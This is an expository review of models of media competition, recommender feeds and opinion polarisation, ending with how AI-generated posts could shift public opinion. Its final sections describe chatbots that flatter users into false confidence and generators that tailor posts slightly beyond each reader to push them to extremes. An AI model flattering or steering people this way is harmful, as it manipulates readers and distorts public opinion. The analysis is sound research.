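In reality people differ in tolerance. Cohen and Peleg (2019), in *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals*, give each person a random tolerance and let them choose the closest source within it. Their formulas imply that two sources facing an evenly spread public leave the centre if more than half of people have a tolerance below 0.5. If tolerances are evenly spread from 0 to 0.5, for example, the sources settle at one third and two thirds, and each reaches 36% of the public instead of the 25% it would reach if both stayed at the centre. For three or more sources, Cohen and Peleg prove that any equilibrium has equal gaps between neighbours. Their sources charge nothing, so low tolerance and exclusive attention are enough to keep them apart.

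The result is weaker if readers also choose sources for reasons other than position. Cohen and Peleg describe an earlier model by De Palma and colleagues in which people sometimes skip the closest seller because of unpredictable personal taste, and all the sellers return to the centre. Readers who pick posts partly for their humour or length would have a similar effect, because a source could no longer reliably win them by being slightly closer to their views.

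### Winning readers or beating a rival

"The largest audience" can mean as many readers as possible or more readers than anyone else. In the example with σ = 0.3, the source that moves from 0.50 to 0.40 raises its audience from 30% to 35%. But its rival at 0.50 now gets everyone from 0.45 to 0.80, which is also 35%. A source that maximises only its lead over the rival therefore gains nothing by moving.

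Wolf and Meir study this difference in elections where people can abstain. In their model, people vote only if the difference between the candidates matters more to them than the effort of voting. Identical candidates therefore get no votes. If that effort is evenly distributed across voters, the candidates can settle where a quarter of the electorate lies on the outer side of each, at 0.25 and 0.75 for an electorate spread evenly from 0 to 1. Giving candidates more reason to care about their margin of victory pulls them closer together. They are driven apart by how strongly turnout responds to the difference between them, not by low turnout itself.

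Readers probably behave more like Cohen and Peleg's clients than like these voters. Wolf and Meir point out that a customer's decision to buy depends only on the best offer, whereas a voter also cares how different the alternative is. Someone who likes a post may read it even if a rival post is just as good. The distinction between audience size and margin still matters, because a source has less reason to separate from its rivals when a system rewards the top-ranked source than when it rewards sources for each reader.

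### Newspapers that compete on price

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) model readers who like news that confirms their beliefs but dislike blatant slant. Two newspapers first choose how to slant their reports, then set their prices, and each reader buys the newspaper whose combination of slant and price they prefer.

If readers' beliefs are evenly spread between −1 and 1, the papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the most extreme readers (−0.25 and 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). A paper that moves inwards wins readers from its rival, as in Hotelling's model. But the two papers also become more alike, which makes undercutting more tempting, so both have to charge less. The loss from lower prices outweighs the gain in readers until the papers are 3 units apart, one and a half times the full range of beliefs.

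Price competition therefore causes the separation, and Mullainathan and Shleifer call it "key to our results". Without it, the papers would only have a reason to move towards the centre. Readers' tastes must also differ, because when all readers hold the same belief, both papers slant towards it equally and the price falls to zero. A source of free posts has no price to protect, so in this model it has no reason to go to the extremes.

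The reports are also less extreme than the points the papers slant towards, because each report is a weighted average of its paper's point and the facts. If the facts are neutral and readers care equally about confirmation and accuracy, the reports appear at −0.75 and 0.75, inside the range of readers' beliefs. They go beyond the most extreme readers' beliefs only if confirmation has more than two thirds of the weight. In a bounded-confidence model, only sources beyond those beliefs could widen the public's range of opinion.

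Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out. Reading only one of two newspapers with opposite slants therefore gives a one-sided picture, but adding the other can complete it, because each reports the facts the other omits.

Price competition can lead outlets to differentiate themselves even when readers have no initial bias. *Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025) models people who want to learn about the world and about what their neighbours think. In the model, broadcasters make their reporting less informative so that their products are harder to substitute for each other, which weakens price competition and fragments society.

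### Outlets that specialise by topic

Sources can also differ in which topics they cover, which can lead readers to disagree even if no source slants the news. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) models people who learn about a proposed policy before deciding whether to approve it. One aspect of the policy, such as the overall quality of a health-care reform, matters to everyone in the same way. Two others, such as its effects on the deficit and on redistribution, matter differently to different people. An outlet has limited space, so more coverage of one aspect means less of another.

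Let g measure how general an outlet's coverage is. At g = 1 it covers only the shared aspect, and at g = 0.5 it gives equal weight to the shared aspect and to the mix of other concerns that its target reader cares about. The value of its coverage to a reader is proportional to

√g + √(1 − g) × cos(θ)

where θ is the angle between the reader's concerns and the target reader's. At g = 0.9, a perfectly matched reader gets a value of 1.26 and a reader at a right angle gets 0.95. At g = 0.5, these values become 1.41 and 0.71. Specialising pleases the target reader and loses people further away.

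As more outlets enter, each expects to serve a narrower group, so it specialises more. With very many outlets, every reader can find ideal coverage at almost no cost. People become better informed about what they personally care about but learn less about what they have in common, and their opinions of the policy become less alike.

The model's formulas give an average correlation of g/2 between two people's opinions, which falls from 0.5 with a single outlet to 0.25 in the limit of very many. In that limit, people with directly opposite concerns have uncorrelated opinions, so they no longer tend to agree, but they don't tend to take opposite sides either. This differs from a split into two camps on a scale, and a study that only counted clusters could miss it.

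Taste, exclusivity and price all lead outlets to offer different coverage. If readers all cared about the same things, every outlet would supply the same coverage. Each reader picks only one outlet, which can charge no more than how much more that reader values its coverage than the best alternative, so a duplicate outlet earns nothing. Perego and Yuksel note that the price can also stand for advertising that readers tolerate, so the model could apply to free media if outlets control how many advertisements they show.

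Perego and Yuksel also relax the one-outlet rule and let people divide a fixed amount of time among several outlets. Society still does worse with very many outlets than with one, although this version assumes a link between coverage and profit instead of deriving it from competition. Limited time can therefore partly replace the one-outlet rule in producing this result. They cite work by Galperti and Trevino in which competition for attention can instead lead outlets to supply similar information, even when readers would value variety. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, add an AI source to a model of this type and find that the remaining producers specialise more once the AI source is reliable enough.

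### Competition for influence

*How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2024) combines media competition with opinion dynamics, but its sources can't change position. In most of its simulations, 500 people respond to one another and to ten sources. Two opposing teams control five sources each and decide when each source publishes facts or misinformation.

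Misinformation extends a source's reach. At the default settings, a false story's influence fades with distance half as fast as a true story's. But publishing misinformation lowers the source's credibility, which reduces its reach among sceptical people. The two teams polarise the public by using their most partisan sources for misinformation while keeping their centrist sources credible.

The teams' goal explains much of this result, because it rewards them for how extreme people's opinions are and not for audience size. Someone halfway between neutral and a team's end of the scale counts for only 0.18 as much as someone at the end, so a team gains little from moderate supporters. Price and exclusive attention play no part, since sources are free and people respond to all of them at once. When Amini and colleagues switched off the effects of both misinformation and credibility, the public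 reached consensus even though the sources stayed apart. The model therefore describes propagandists competing for influence, and it doesn't show that seeking readers polarises anyone.

### When seeking readers is enough

A source of free posts that cares only about its number of readers has no price to protect and nothing to gain from extreme opinions as such. It can still gain by avoiding crowded positions. Suppose a share p of the public holds one opinion and the rest hold another, too far away for any source to reach both. Each person follows r sources, picked at random from those they accept. If k sources serve the majority, each gets a share pr/k of the public, while a lone source serving the minority gets 1 − p. A newcomer that would be the kth source for the majority does better with the minority if

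k > r × p/(1 − p)

For the 80/20 public with r = 1, the threshold is 4, so the fifth source leaves. If people follow three sources each, the threshold rises to 12 and the thirteenth source is the first to leave. If people follow every source they accept, no source leaves, however many enter. The 2014 model's audience count leads to the same conclusion.

The formula also shows that the smaller the minority, the more sources there must be before one does better by publishing for it. If the public is split 60/40, the second source does better with the minority. If the split is 95/5, the twentieth source is the first to do so. If everybody holds the same opinion, every source publishes at that position, however many there are.

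Low tolerance matters because it prevents one source from reaching both groups. Once the tolerance σ exceeds half the distance between them, a source in the middle can reach everyone, and if people choose at random among acceptable sources, it can't gain audience by moving. If people always choose the closest source, higher tolerance does less to keep sources in the middle, since several sources will still spread out to avoid sharing readers.

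Audience-seeking alone is therefore most likely to separate sources when tolerance is low, attention is exclusive, many sources compete and the public is already divided. An existing division is harder to attribute to the sources. In the 80/20 example with σ = 0.15, the two groups were already too far apart to influence each other before the fifth source arrived, and its posts at 0.70 change nobody's opinion.

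## Simulations with opposed media and personalised feeds

In the 2014 model, sources react to each other and people pick sources at random. Other simulations drop one of these assumptions. Some fix the positions of two opposed sources, or nearly fix them, and track how the public's opinions change. Others add a recommender, the platform software that decides which posts each user sees, and make it favour posts close to the user's own opinion.

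### Two opposed sources that never move

In *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, Zheng and Porter (2026) add two fixed media sources to the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, at equal distances on either side of the centre. Their opinion scale runs from −1 to 1, so distances in their model are half as large when converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

At each step, the simulation picks one person. With probability 0.1 that person reads a source and moves halfway towards it. Otherwise they meet a random person, and the two compromise at the midpoint if they are within tolerance. Tolerance limits only these conversations. Reading always has an effect, because Zheng and Porter assume that mass media reach people of every opinion. But people more often choose the source closer to their own view. For someone at a distance z above the centre, the chance of choosing the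 upper source is

1 / (1 + e^(−10z))

This gives 50% for a person at 0.50, 62% at 0.55 and 88% at 0.70.

The public always ended in one or two large clusters. With sources at 0.25 and 0.75, the change from two clusters to one came at a tolerance σ of about 0.25, roughly the same as without media. If the sources were far enough apart, the single cluster drifted from the middle towards one of them at random.

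Suppose the whole cluster has drifted to 0.55, with sources at 0.25 and 0.75. The upper source, 0.20 away, gets 62% of readings, and the lower source, 0.30 away, gets 38%. The average gap, counting downward gaps as negative, is 0.62 × 0.20 − 0.38 × 0.30 = +0.01, so the cluster moves further from the centre. With sources at 0.35 and 0.65, the average gap is 0.62 × 0.10 − 0.38 × 0.20 ≈ −0.01, so the cluster moves back towards the centre.

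If m is each source's distance from the centre, the cluster comes to rest where

z = m × tanh(5z)

When m is 0.2 or less, the only solution is z = 0, so sources between 0.3 and 0.7 cause no drift. With sources at 0.25 and 0.75, the cluster settles near 0.68. With sources at 0 and 1, it settles near 0.99. (Zheng and Porter's printed formula for z is an approximation to this equation, and puts the last figure at 0.91.)

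The drift also requires people to favour the closer source. If they chose at random, the two pulls would balance only at the centre, so the cluster would always return there. If their preference were 40% as steep, even sources at 0 and 1 would not start a drift. A recommender that usually showed people the closer source would have the same effect as this preference.

Counting clusters would classify this outcome as consensus, even though nearly everyone may have moved close to one extreme. The consensus can also break down later. In one run with σ at 0.325 and sources at 0.175 and 0.825, the cluster stopped drifting after about 3 million steps, and a second one appeared on the opposite side after about 10 million. Presumably a few people read the distant source twice in quick succession. One reading moves a person from 0.79 to 0.48, still within tolerance of the cluster, but a second moves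 them to 0.33, too far away for the cluster to pull them back.

### Influencers who compete for followers

Helfmann, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling opinion dynamics under the impact of influencer and media strategies*, simulate 250 people, two media outlets and four influencers. Opinions have two dimensions, such as economic and social policy, and the outlets start at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Each person follows exactly one outlet and one influencer, and can change influencer but not outlet.

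An influencer influences followers twice as strongly as an outlet does, and four times as strongly as other people do. In the main runs, people influence each other less as their opinions get further apart, with no fixed cutoff. Each influencer and outlet also moves slowly towards the average opinion of its followers. If that average stayed fixed for two units of time, an influencer would close about 18% of the gap and an outlet about 2%.

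People first gathered around the four influencers. The outlets then split these clusters into roughly eight groups. People began to switch to influencers who were closer to them and whose followers mostly read the same outlet as they did, and by time 2 most of the public was in two clusters near the outlets. These clusters would eventually merge, because the outlets keep following their readers and no tolerance limit blocks influence, but the division could still last through an election campaign.

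Helfmann and colleagues also added a fifth influencer, who started at the centre with no followers and moved steadily to an extreme position at (1.5, 1.5). The newcomer ended with about 18% of the public, and a new cluster formed nearby. The researchers conclude that moving to an extreme can win followers. But an equal split among five influencers would give each 20%, and they do not compare the result with a newcomer who stayed at the centre. The example shows that an influencer can take followers along to an extreme, but not whether moving there wins more followers than staying at the centre.

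They then calculated how a sixth influencer could best limit the newcomer's following. The best response was to move to the extreme alongside the newcomer, taking followers on the way. This cut the newcomer's final share from 18% to 4%, which agrees with the theory of exclusive attention, in which a position loses value as more sources occupy it.

### A feed that favours nearby opinions

In the published version of their study, *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (2019), Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues leave out sources altogether and change only who meets whom. They keep the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, with both people moving to the midpoint. But after picking person i at random, they pick the partner j with probability

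p_i(j) = d_ij^(−γ) / Σ_k d_ik^(−γ)

where d_ij is the distance between the two opinions, the sum runs over everyone except i, and γ is the strength of the feed's bias. At γ = 0, every partner is equally likely, as in the original model. (Distances below 0.0001 count as 0.0001, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose a person at 0.50 has three possible partners.

| Partner's opinion | Distance | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.6 |
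|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 33% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 33% | 8% | 3% |

In simulations of 500 people, run 100 times for each setting, a stronger bias produced more clusters. At σ = 0.32, the public forms one cluster without the bias, but the average number of clusters was close to two at γ = 1.6. At σ = 0.35, extra clusters began to appear at γ = 1.3. At σ = 0.2, where the original model gives two clusters, the bias raised the number towards three. Above σ = 0.4, however, the public always reached a single cluster eventually.

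This took much longer as γ rose. At σ = 0.4, the number of interactions per person roughly followed 35 × exp(γ^3.4), a curve that Sîrbu and colleagues draw as a visual guide. It gives 35 interactions at γ = 0, 95 at γ = 1 and about 4,900 at γ = 1.6. The process slows because a compromise reduces disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two people, and the feed mostly pairs people who are already close. When people 0.20 apart move to their midpoint, they remove ten times as much distance as people 0.02 apart.

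This slowdown does not depend on bounded confidence. Even at σ = 1, many clusters coexisted for a long time before merging. Users who stay on a platform for a few years, or debate an issue for a few months, might never reach the consensus the model predicts in the long run.

When the simulation started with the public already divided by a gap in the middle of the opinion scale, people needed a higher tolerance to reach consensus, and a stronger bias raised the tolerance needed even further. However, Sîrbu and colleagues cite work by Gargiulo and Gandica in which a preference for similar friends makes consensus easier under the same compromise rule. They suggest that the difference may come from the rare meetings between people with distant opinions, which their own model still allows.

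### How a feed can weaken an extreme source

Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues (2023), in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments*, add media sources with fixed opinions to this model. After each conversation, a person also reads a source with probability p_m, and responds only if its opinion is within their tolerance. When there are several sources, the feed chooses among them with the same formula it uses for people. Pansanella and colleagues ran each setting 100 times with 100 simulated people.

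When a single source held the extreme opinion 0 and the public's tolerance was 0.5, everyone ended up agreeing with it. At lower tolerances, only part of the public did, and a stronger feed bias made that part smaller. The rest formed either an "opposition" cluster on the other side of the scale or several small clusters.

The feed has this effect because an extreme source can influence people with distant opinions only through other people. With σ = 0.4, a source at 0 cannot directly affect someone at 0.60. But if that person talks to someone at 0.30, both move to 0.45. If the first person then talks to someone at 0.15, they move to 0.30, where the source can affect them directly. A feed that favours nearby opinions makes such conversations rare. At γ = 1.5, the person at 0.60 is 58 times as likely to meet a given person at 0.62 as a given person at 0.30. Meanwhile, the person at 0.30 keeps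 reading the source, and a single reading moves them to 0.15, too far away to influence anyone at 0.60.

With only one source, the feed cannot select between sources, so everyone encounters the extreme message equally often. The protection comes entirely from filtering conversations.

Frequent messages can also limit a source's influence. In Pineda and Buendía's model, which has no feed, the cluster of people with extreme opinions was largest when people read the source at a low or intermediate rate.

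A feed that protects people from an extreme source can leave the public more divided by both measures of polarisation. If everyone moves to the extreme view at 0, the public is in full agreement and its scaled standard deviation is 0. If the feed keeps half the public at 0.70, fewer people hold the extreme view, but there are two clusters and the scaled standard deviation is 0.70.

The effect of the feed also varied with the sources on offer:

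- With sources at 0.05 and 0.95 and a low tolerance, some people stayed in the middle, and a stronger bias increased their number while splitting them into smaller groups. At a tolerance of 0.4, the two sources could divide a public that would otherwise have agreed, and the feed made the fragmentation worse.
- With a third source at 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.4, many people were within reach of two sources at once and kept changing their minds. A strong bias calmed this movement, because the feed rarely showed people the more distant of the two.

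Pansanella and colleagues also compared the model with Italian Twitter posts about footballers taking the knee during Euro 2020. Users were split into two opposed camps during the first matches, but by the final stages most of the same users favoured the gesture. Of several simulations, the one that came closest to this change had a strong feed bias, a source that favoured the gesture and tolerances estimated from the data. They selected it after seeing the outcome, so the mechanism could explain the shift, but the comparison cannot establish that Twitter's feed contributed to it.

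### Creators who follow the audience they are given

A feed can also separate people who never talk to each other. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform that shows content at 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If each viewing moves a person 10% of the way towards the content, two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 are at 0.17 and 0.83 after ten viewings. The separation requires content at the extremes. If the feed had posts at every position and showed each person the closest one, nobody would move.

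As a remedy, they replace some recommendations with random content. If a fifth of the posts come from anywhere on the scale, the average post shown to someone above 0.5 is at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so opinions fluctuate around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. In their simulations, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. But they measure engagement as the person's opinion multiplied by the post's position, so a platform that maximised this measure would show everyone content at 1 and produce agreement.

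In those examples the opinions expressed in the content are fixed. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, let creators adapt as well. Each creator moves towards the average opinion of the users who watched their content, but partly keeps to their previous and original positions. Users follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which has no tolerance limit. They respond to what they watch and to their social contacts, but partly keep their original opinions. Creators have no links to each other, so none can copy or oppose a rival.

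In a simplified model, segments form even without social contacts or attachment to original opinions. Six users are at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and two creators are at 0.45 and 0.55. The feed shows each user the closest creator, so the creator at 0.45 gets the three lower users, who average 0.3, and the creator at 0.55 gets the three upper users, who average 0.7. Each creator moves 30% of the way to their audience's average, and each user then moves 30% of the way to their creator.

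| Round | Lower creator | Lower users' average | Upper creator | Upper users' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.332 | 0.595 | 0.669 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.347 | 0.617 | 0.653 |
| Limit | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

The gap between the creators grows from 0.10 to 0.28 because the feed gives them different viewers and each creator responds only to their own. An opposing link could also widen the gap, but these creators have none. Neither creator tries to win a larger audience. The creators' positions alone would suggest growing polarisation. The users do form two groups, but they become less spread out overall, with their scaled standard deviation falling from 0.43 to 0.28.

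The full simulation had 600 users, 50 creators and opinions in two dimensions. The feed offered each user the five creators closest in opinion, and the user was more likely to pick a closer one. Distinct clusters of users formed around creators and became sharper over time. Offering fewer creators produced more clusters, and giving users more social contacts reduced clustering. Schüepp and colleagues also prove that a feed which always shows the closest creator locks users into fixed audiences. The proof assumes that creators never move and that users have no social contacts, so the evidence for adaptive creators comes from the simulation.

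With their correction, the feed recommends creators close to an average opinion rather than to the user's own. The average covers the user and everyone who can influence them through at most d links in the social network. If a user at 0.2 has two direct influences at 0.3 and 0.7, then at d = 1 the feed recommends creators near 0.4. Setting d = 0 gives the ordinary personalised feed.

A larger d reduced clustering but showed users content further from their own opinions, which the paper counts as lower satisfaction. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering fell sharply and satisfaction stayed high, whereas at d = 6 satisfaction was much lower. The correction depends on users having contacts with different views, since a user whose contacts all share their opinion would get much the same feed as before.

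The earlier *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), models the same loop without a social network. They prove that the system always polarises when the feed influences both users and creators. They also found that common ways of adding diversity don't prevent this, while limiting each user to the most relevant items can help. This need not contradict the finding that fewer options produce more clusters, because Lin and colleagues treat polarisation as a loss of diversity. A public in many small clusters could therefore count as polarised by Schüepp and colleagues' standard but not by theirs.

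Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, found that some starting distributions of opinion polarise more easily than others under a personalised feed. They also found that much of the content had little effect on opinions and that viral content could reduce polarisation.

### What the feed does whatever the sources publish

If every source copied the most popular one, they could all end up at 0.50, and several of the results above would disappear. In Zheng and Porter's model, everyone would read the same central message and move towards it, however far from it they started. De Pasquale and colleagues' two users would both approach 0.50. Schüepp and colleagues' users would also move towards the centre, as far as their original opinions and social contacts allowed. In these models, the feed or the reader's preference determines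 who gets which message, so it can divide people only if the messages differ.

The extra clusters and slow convergence in Sîrbu and colleagues' model would remain if AI generators imitated one another, because that model has no media sources and its feed acts on conversations between people. Pansanella and colleagues' runs with a single source at 0.5 come close to testing imitation combined with a biased feed. A large group gathered around the source, but unless tolerance was high, small groups stayed near the extremes and grew as the feed's bias increased. Imitation would therefore not guarantee consensus on a platform whose feed keeps people with different views from meeting.

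All of these feeds favour agreement, on the assumption that it engages people. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them, so a feed that maximises engagement may show users views far from their own. Such a feed would divide people less than these simulations suggest under bounded confidence, where posts beyond a person's tolerance have no effect, but it could divide them more if distant views repel people. Field experiments that change real feeds can test which happens.

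## What changes in the models when the sources are AI systems

The 2014 model represents each source as a number between 0 and 1 that changes at each step. The equations contain no editor, owner or political motive, so they work the same way whether a newspaper or a language model writes the messages. The model includes human psychology only in how it represents readers. AI sources can still change the outcome if they change the values that go into the equations, or if they do something the equations leave out, such as writing a different post for each reader.

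### Five values that AI could change

*Influence of media on collective debates* uses separate symbols for the speed and tolerance of readers and of sources, so one can change the sources without changing the readers' rule.

| Quantity | In the 2014 simulations | With AI sources |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | A few, or 10,000 | Can grow at almost no cost |
| Speed of adjustment | Same as the readers' | Could be much higher |
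| Signs of the links | All positive, or half negative | Depend on the reward or the operator's instructions |
| Starting positions | Random | Probably close together |
| Readers' tolerance for sources | Same as for other people | Could be lower or higher |

People in the model pick a source at random, so adding AI accounts increases the share of their reading that comes from AI. If 90 AI accounts that all post at 0.80 are added to a model with ten newspapers, 90% of what people read comes from those accounts. On a real platform the recommender decides who sees what, so 90 accounts might get little more exposure than one. Weber, Atran and Davis (2022) argue in *Bounded Confidence* that social media is especially vulnerable to automated influence campaigns because of its like-minded clusters.

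Cheap entry has a different effect when each reader follows only one source, because some newcomers then do better by serving a minority. An operator with many accounts would serve minorities sooner than independent rivals would, because accounts with the same slant would take readers from each other. The owner of two television stations in Spitzer's example gave them different slants for the same reason.

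A source's speed affects what people read while their opinions are still changing. If an AI source adjusts ten times per step and copies a fixed leader 0.50 away, it closes the gap to 0.014 within one step, while a source that adjusts at the readers' speed needs ten steps. Sources that copy quickly are so more likely to converge before a dominant cluster of people forms, while they still have more influence on the outcome. With an opposing link and the same tenfold speed, the rival that took four steps to move from 0.70 to 1 would get there within one step.

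Finding a better position takes longer than moving to one, because the source has to measure its audience. With 10,000 people and ten sources, a position that reaches 40% of the public gets about 400 readers per step, and one that reaches 41% gets about 410. Chance typically shifts each count by about 20. A source would need around 31 steps at each position to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and by then its readers would have had 62 conversations. A generator that relies on predicted engagement can avoid this delay, but only if the predictions remain accurate for readers whose opinions have moved.

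### An instruction that works like an opposing link

The signs of the links determine which of the 2014 model's two main results occurs, and using a language model as a source does not determine those signs. A generator moves away from a popular rival only if its reward or its operator makes it, but an operator can do this with a one-line instruction.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, examined a real instruction of this sort. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the language model Grok to add context to posts. One of the four guidelines in its published prompt is to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". The researchers ran the prompt on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok supported the stance of pro-life posts more often than that of pro-choice posts, by an estimated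 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed the guideline about mainstream narratives, they no longer found a statistically significant bias.

The guideline resembles an opposing link, but it may have acted more like a fixed position. A source with an opposing link would have leaned the other way if it had treated the pro-life view as mainstream. The audit covered only one topic, so we can't tell from it whether Grok would have done the same.

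### A slant that many models share

AI sources are unlikely to start at random positions. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the author's meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and found that the models shifted the scores in largely similar ways across families, perhaps because they learned from overlapping data. One of Google's Gemma models shifted tweets towards "in favour" on five of six topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism.

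The scores measure how confident a set of classifiers was about a text's stance, so a post can score as more extreme just because the edit made it clearer. But clearer writing should make posts on both sides score as more extreme, so it wouldn't by itself explain an average shift in one direction.

Sources that start in similar positions separate more slowly, because an opposing link multiplies the existing gap. A source 0.01 from a fixed leader needs 13 steps to get 0.30 away, and a source at the same position as the leader never moves. If the sources copy each other, they stay within the range where they started, so a shared slant can become the only message.

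To see what such a slant does to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues put the AI between people. People follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which they partly keep their original opinions, but they see an edited version of each contact's opinion. In the simplest case, the edit turns an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the position that the AI leaves unchanged and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what the author meant. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, a post at 0.50 becomes 0.53. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" who always holds opinion ν.

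The small edit adds up because people respond to edited posts, then write posts that the AI edits again. If everyone puts a weight λ on their original opinion and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in the average opinion equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.1 this factor is 4.7, so edits that add 0.03 on average move the public's average opinion from 0.50 to about 0.64. With λ = 0.3 the factor is 1.9. In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits estimated from real model output, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias.

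A shared slant moves public opinion without necessarily dividing it. If everyone has the same contacts, the AI changes the social influence on each person by the same amount, so the final difference between any two people's opinions is λ times their original difference, with or without the AI. With λ = 0.1, two people who start 0.40 apart end 0.04 apart. We should therefore expect a shared slant to shift average opinion, and a count of clusters would not detect that shift.

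### Whether people listen to an AI they disagree with

Readers may have a different tolerance for AI sources than for people. If they distrust posts labelled as AI-written, a source at 0.50 might reach only people whose opinions are within 0.1 of its own, or 20% of an evenly spread public, instead of the 40% within 0.2. If they consider AI unusually authoritative, the source could reach people who would ignore a human with the same view.

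Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, compares a limited tolerance for AI with an unlimited one. An "oracle" reports the average opinion of 500 people, who otherwise follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the oracle's report (weight β) and the opinion that rule would give them (weight 1 − β).

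When everyone always took the oracle into account, the population reached consensus, even with β at 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.02. Suppose two equal clusters are at 0.20 and 0.80, so the oracle reports 0.50. With β = 0.01, both clusters move 1% of the way towards 0.50 at each step. After 132 steps the gap between them is under 0.16, so people with a tolerance of 0.16 can hear the other cluster and merge with it.

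When people listened to the oracle only if its report was within their tolerance, separate clusters usually remained. In the example, the oracle is 0.30 from both clusters and affects neither. A few runs with a fairly high tolerance ended in one cluster, mostly when the oracle's weight was low, possibly because people moved towards the oracle slowly enough to bring others with them. Rodrigo's oracle is not designed to attract an audience and has no competitors, though Rodrigo leaves competing oracles to later work.

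*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) adds an AI with a fixed opinion to the Hegselmann–Krause model. Some people ignore the AI, some combine its opinion with their neighbours' and some rely on it completely. Opinions were 38.6% more diverse when everyone partly relied on the AI than when nobody used it. When everyone relied on it completely, they all adopted its opinion. The spread of opinions also depended on the AI's opinion, and was smallest when that was in the middle of the scale.

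*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a weighted average back to them. People in this model have no tolerance limit, so their beliefs always converge. If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably brings the consensus closer to the average of everyone's original information, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has already shaped. Groups that attract more engagement can receive more weight in training, which would give them more influence over the consensus.

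### A separate post for every reader

In all these models, a source has one position at a time. A language model can instead write a separate post for each reader. If person i has opinion x_i and reads a post whose position y_i is within the tolerance, their opinion moves by μ(y_i − x_i).

If the generator matches each post to its reader's opinion, y_i = x_i and the update is zero. The post is always within the reader's tolerance, however low, so the generator keeps everyone who sees its posts and changes nobody's mind. A rival trying to copy it would have no single position to move towards.

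If one such generator has no rivals, its posts preserve existing differences of opinion without adding new ones. People still influence each other when they talk, so the public forms the same clusters it would have formed without media, though more slowly if reading replaces conversation. Mirrored posts can also displace a source that would have brought people together. For instance, with a tolerance of 0.6, a single source at 0.50 would draw an evenly spread public to the centre.

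Partial mirroring can unite people whom an ordinary post would not reach. Suppose the generator wants to bring everyone to a position c, but gives weight τ to each reader's current opinion:

y_i = (1 − τ)c + τx_i

The post is then (1 − τ) times as far from the reader as c is, so it reaches everyone within σ/(1 − τ) of c. With σ = 0.2 and c = 0.50, an untailored post reaches 40% of an evenly spread public, while a post tailored with τ = 0.5 reaches 80%. Readers' opinions move more slowly, however, because each post is closer to what they already think. At μ = 0.3, the gap between two readers who accept every post halves after about two untailored posts, but takes between four and five posts to halve when τ = 0.5.

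The zero update from a post that matches the reader's opinion depends on treating that opinion as a position. Someone who wants a tax rate of 40% has no reason to change their mind after reading a post in favour of 40%. But if the scale measures confidence that a claim is true, a post that agrees with the reader can count as evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who states a view and a chatbot that picks whichever reply will most strengthen it. The user updates rationally but does not know that the chatbot selects replies to please them, and can become confident of something false.

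For example, suppose two people give a claim probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each tells a chatbot which view they find more likely, and the chatbot only agrees. If they think its reply is twice as probable if their view is true as if it is false, two such replies move them to 86% and 14%.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tests for this effect in people by comparing the final choices of participants who initially leaned in opposite directions, with and without an AI chat. In one estimate, the chat brought the two groups 0.05 standard deviations closer together, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect (p = 0.18). The participants were chatting about decisions, so this is only indirect evidence about posts in a feed.

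### Posts slightly more extreme than their readers

Now suppose the generator puts each post a small distance δ beyond its reader, on the side away from the centre. Each reading moves the reader outwards by μδ. With μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the shift is 0.015, so after 27 readings, readers who start at 0.45 and 0.55 are within 0.05 of opposite ends of the scale.

Low tolerance for differing opinions normally limits the reach of an extreme source, but it doesn't here, because each post is only slightly more extreme than its reader's current opinion. The range of opinions can also widen, because people now average their views with posts outside that range.

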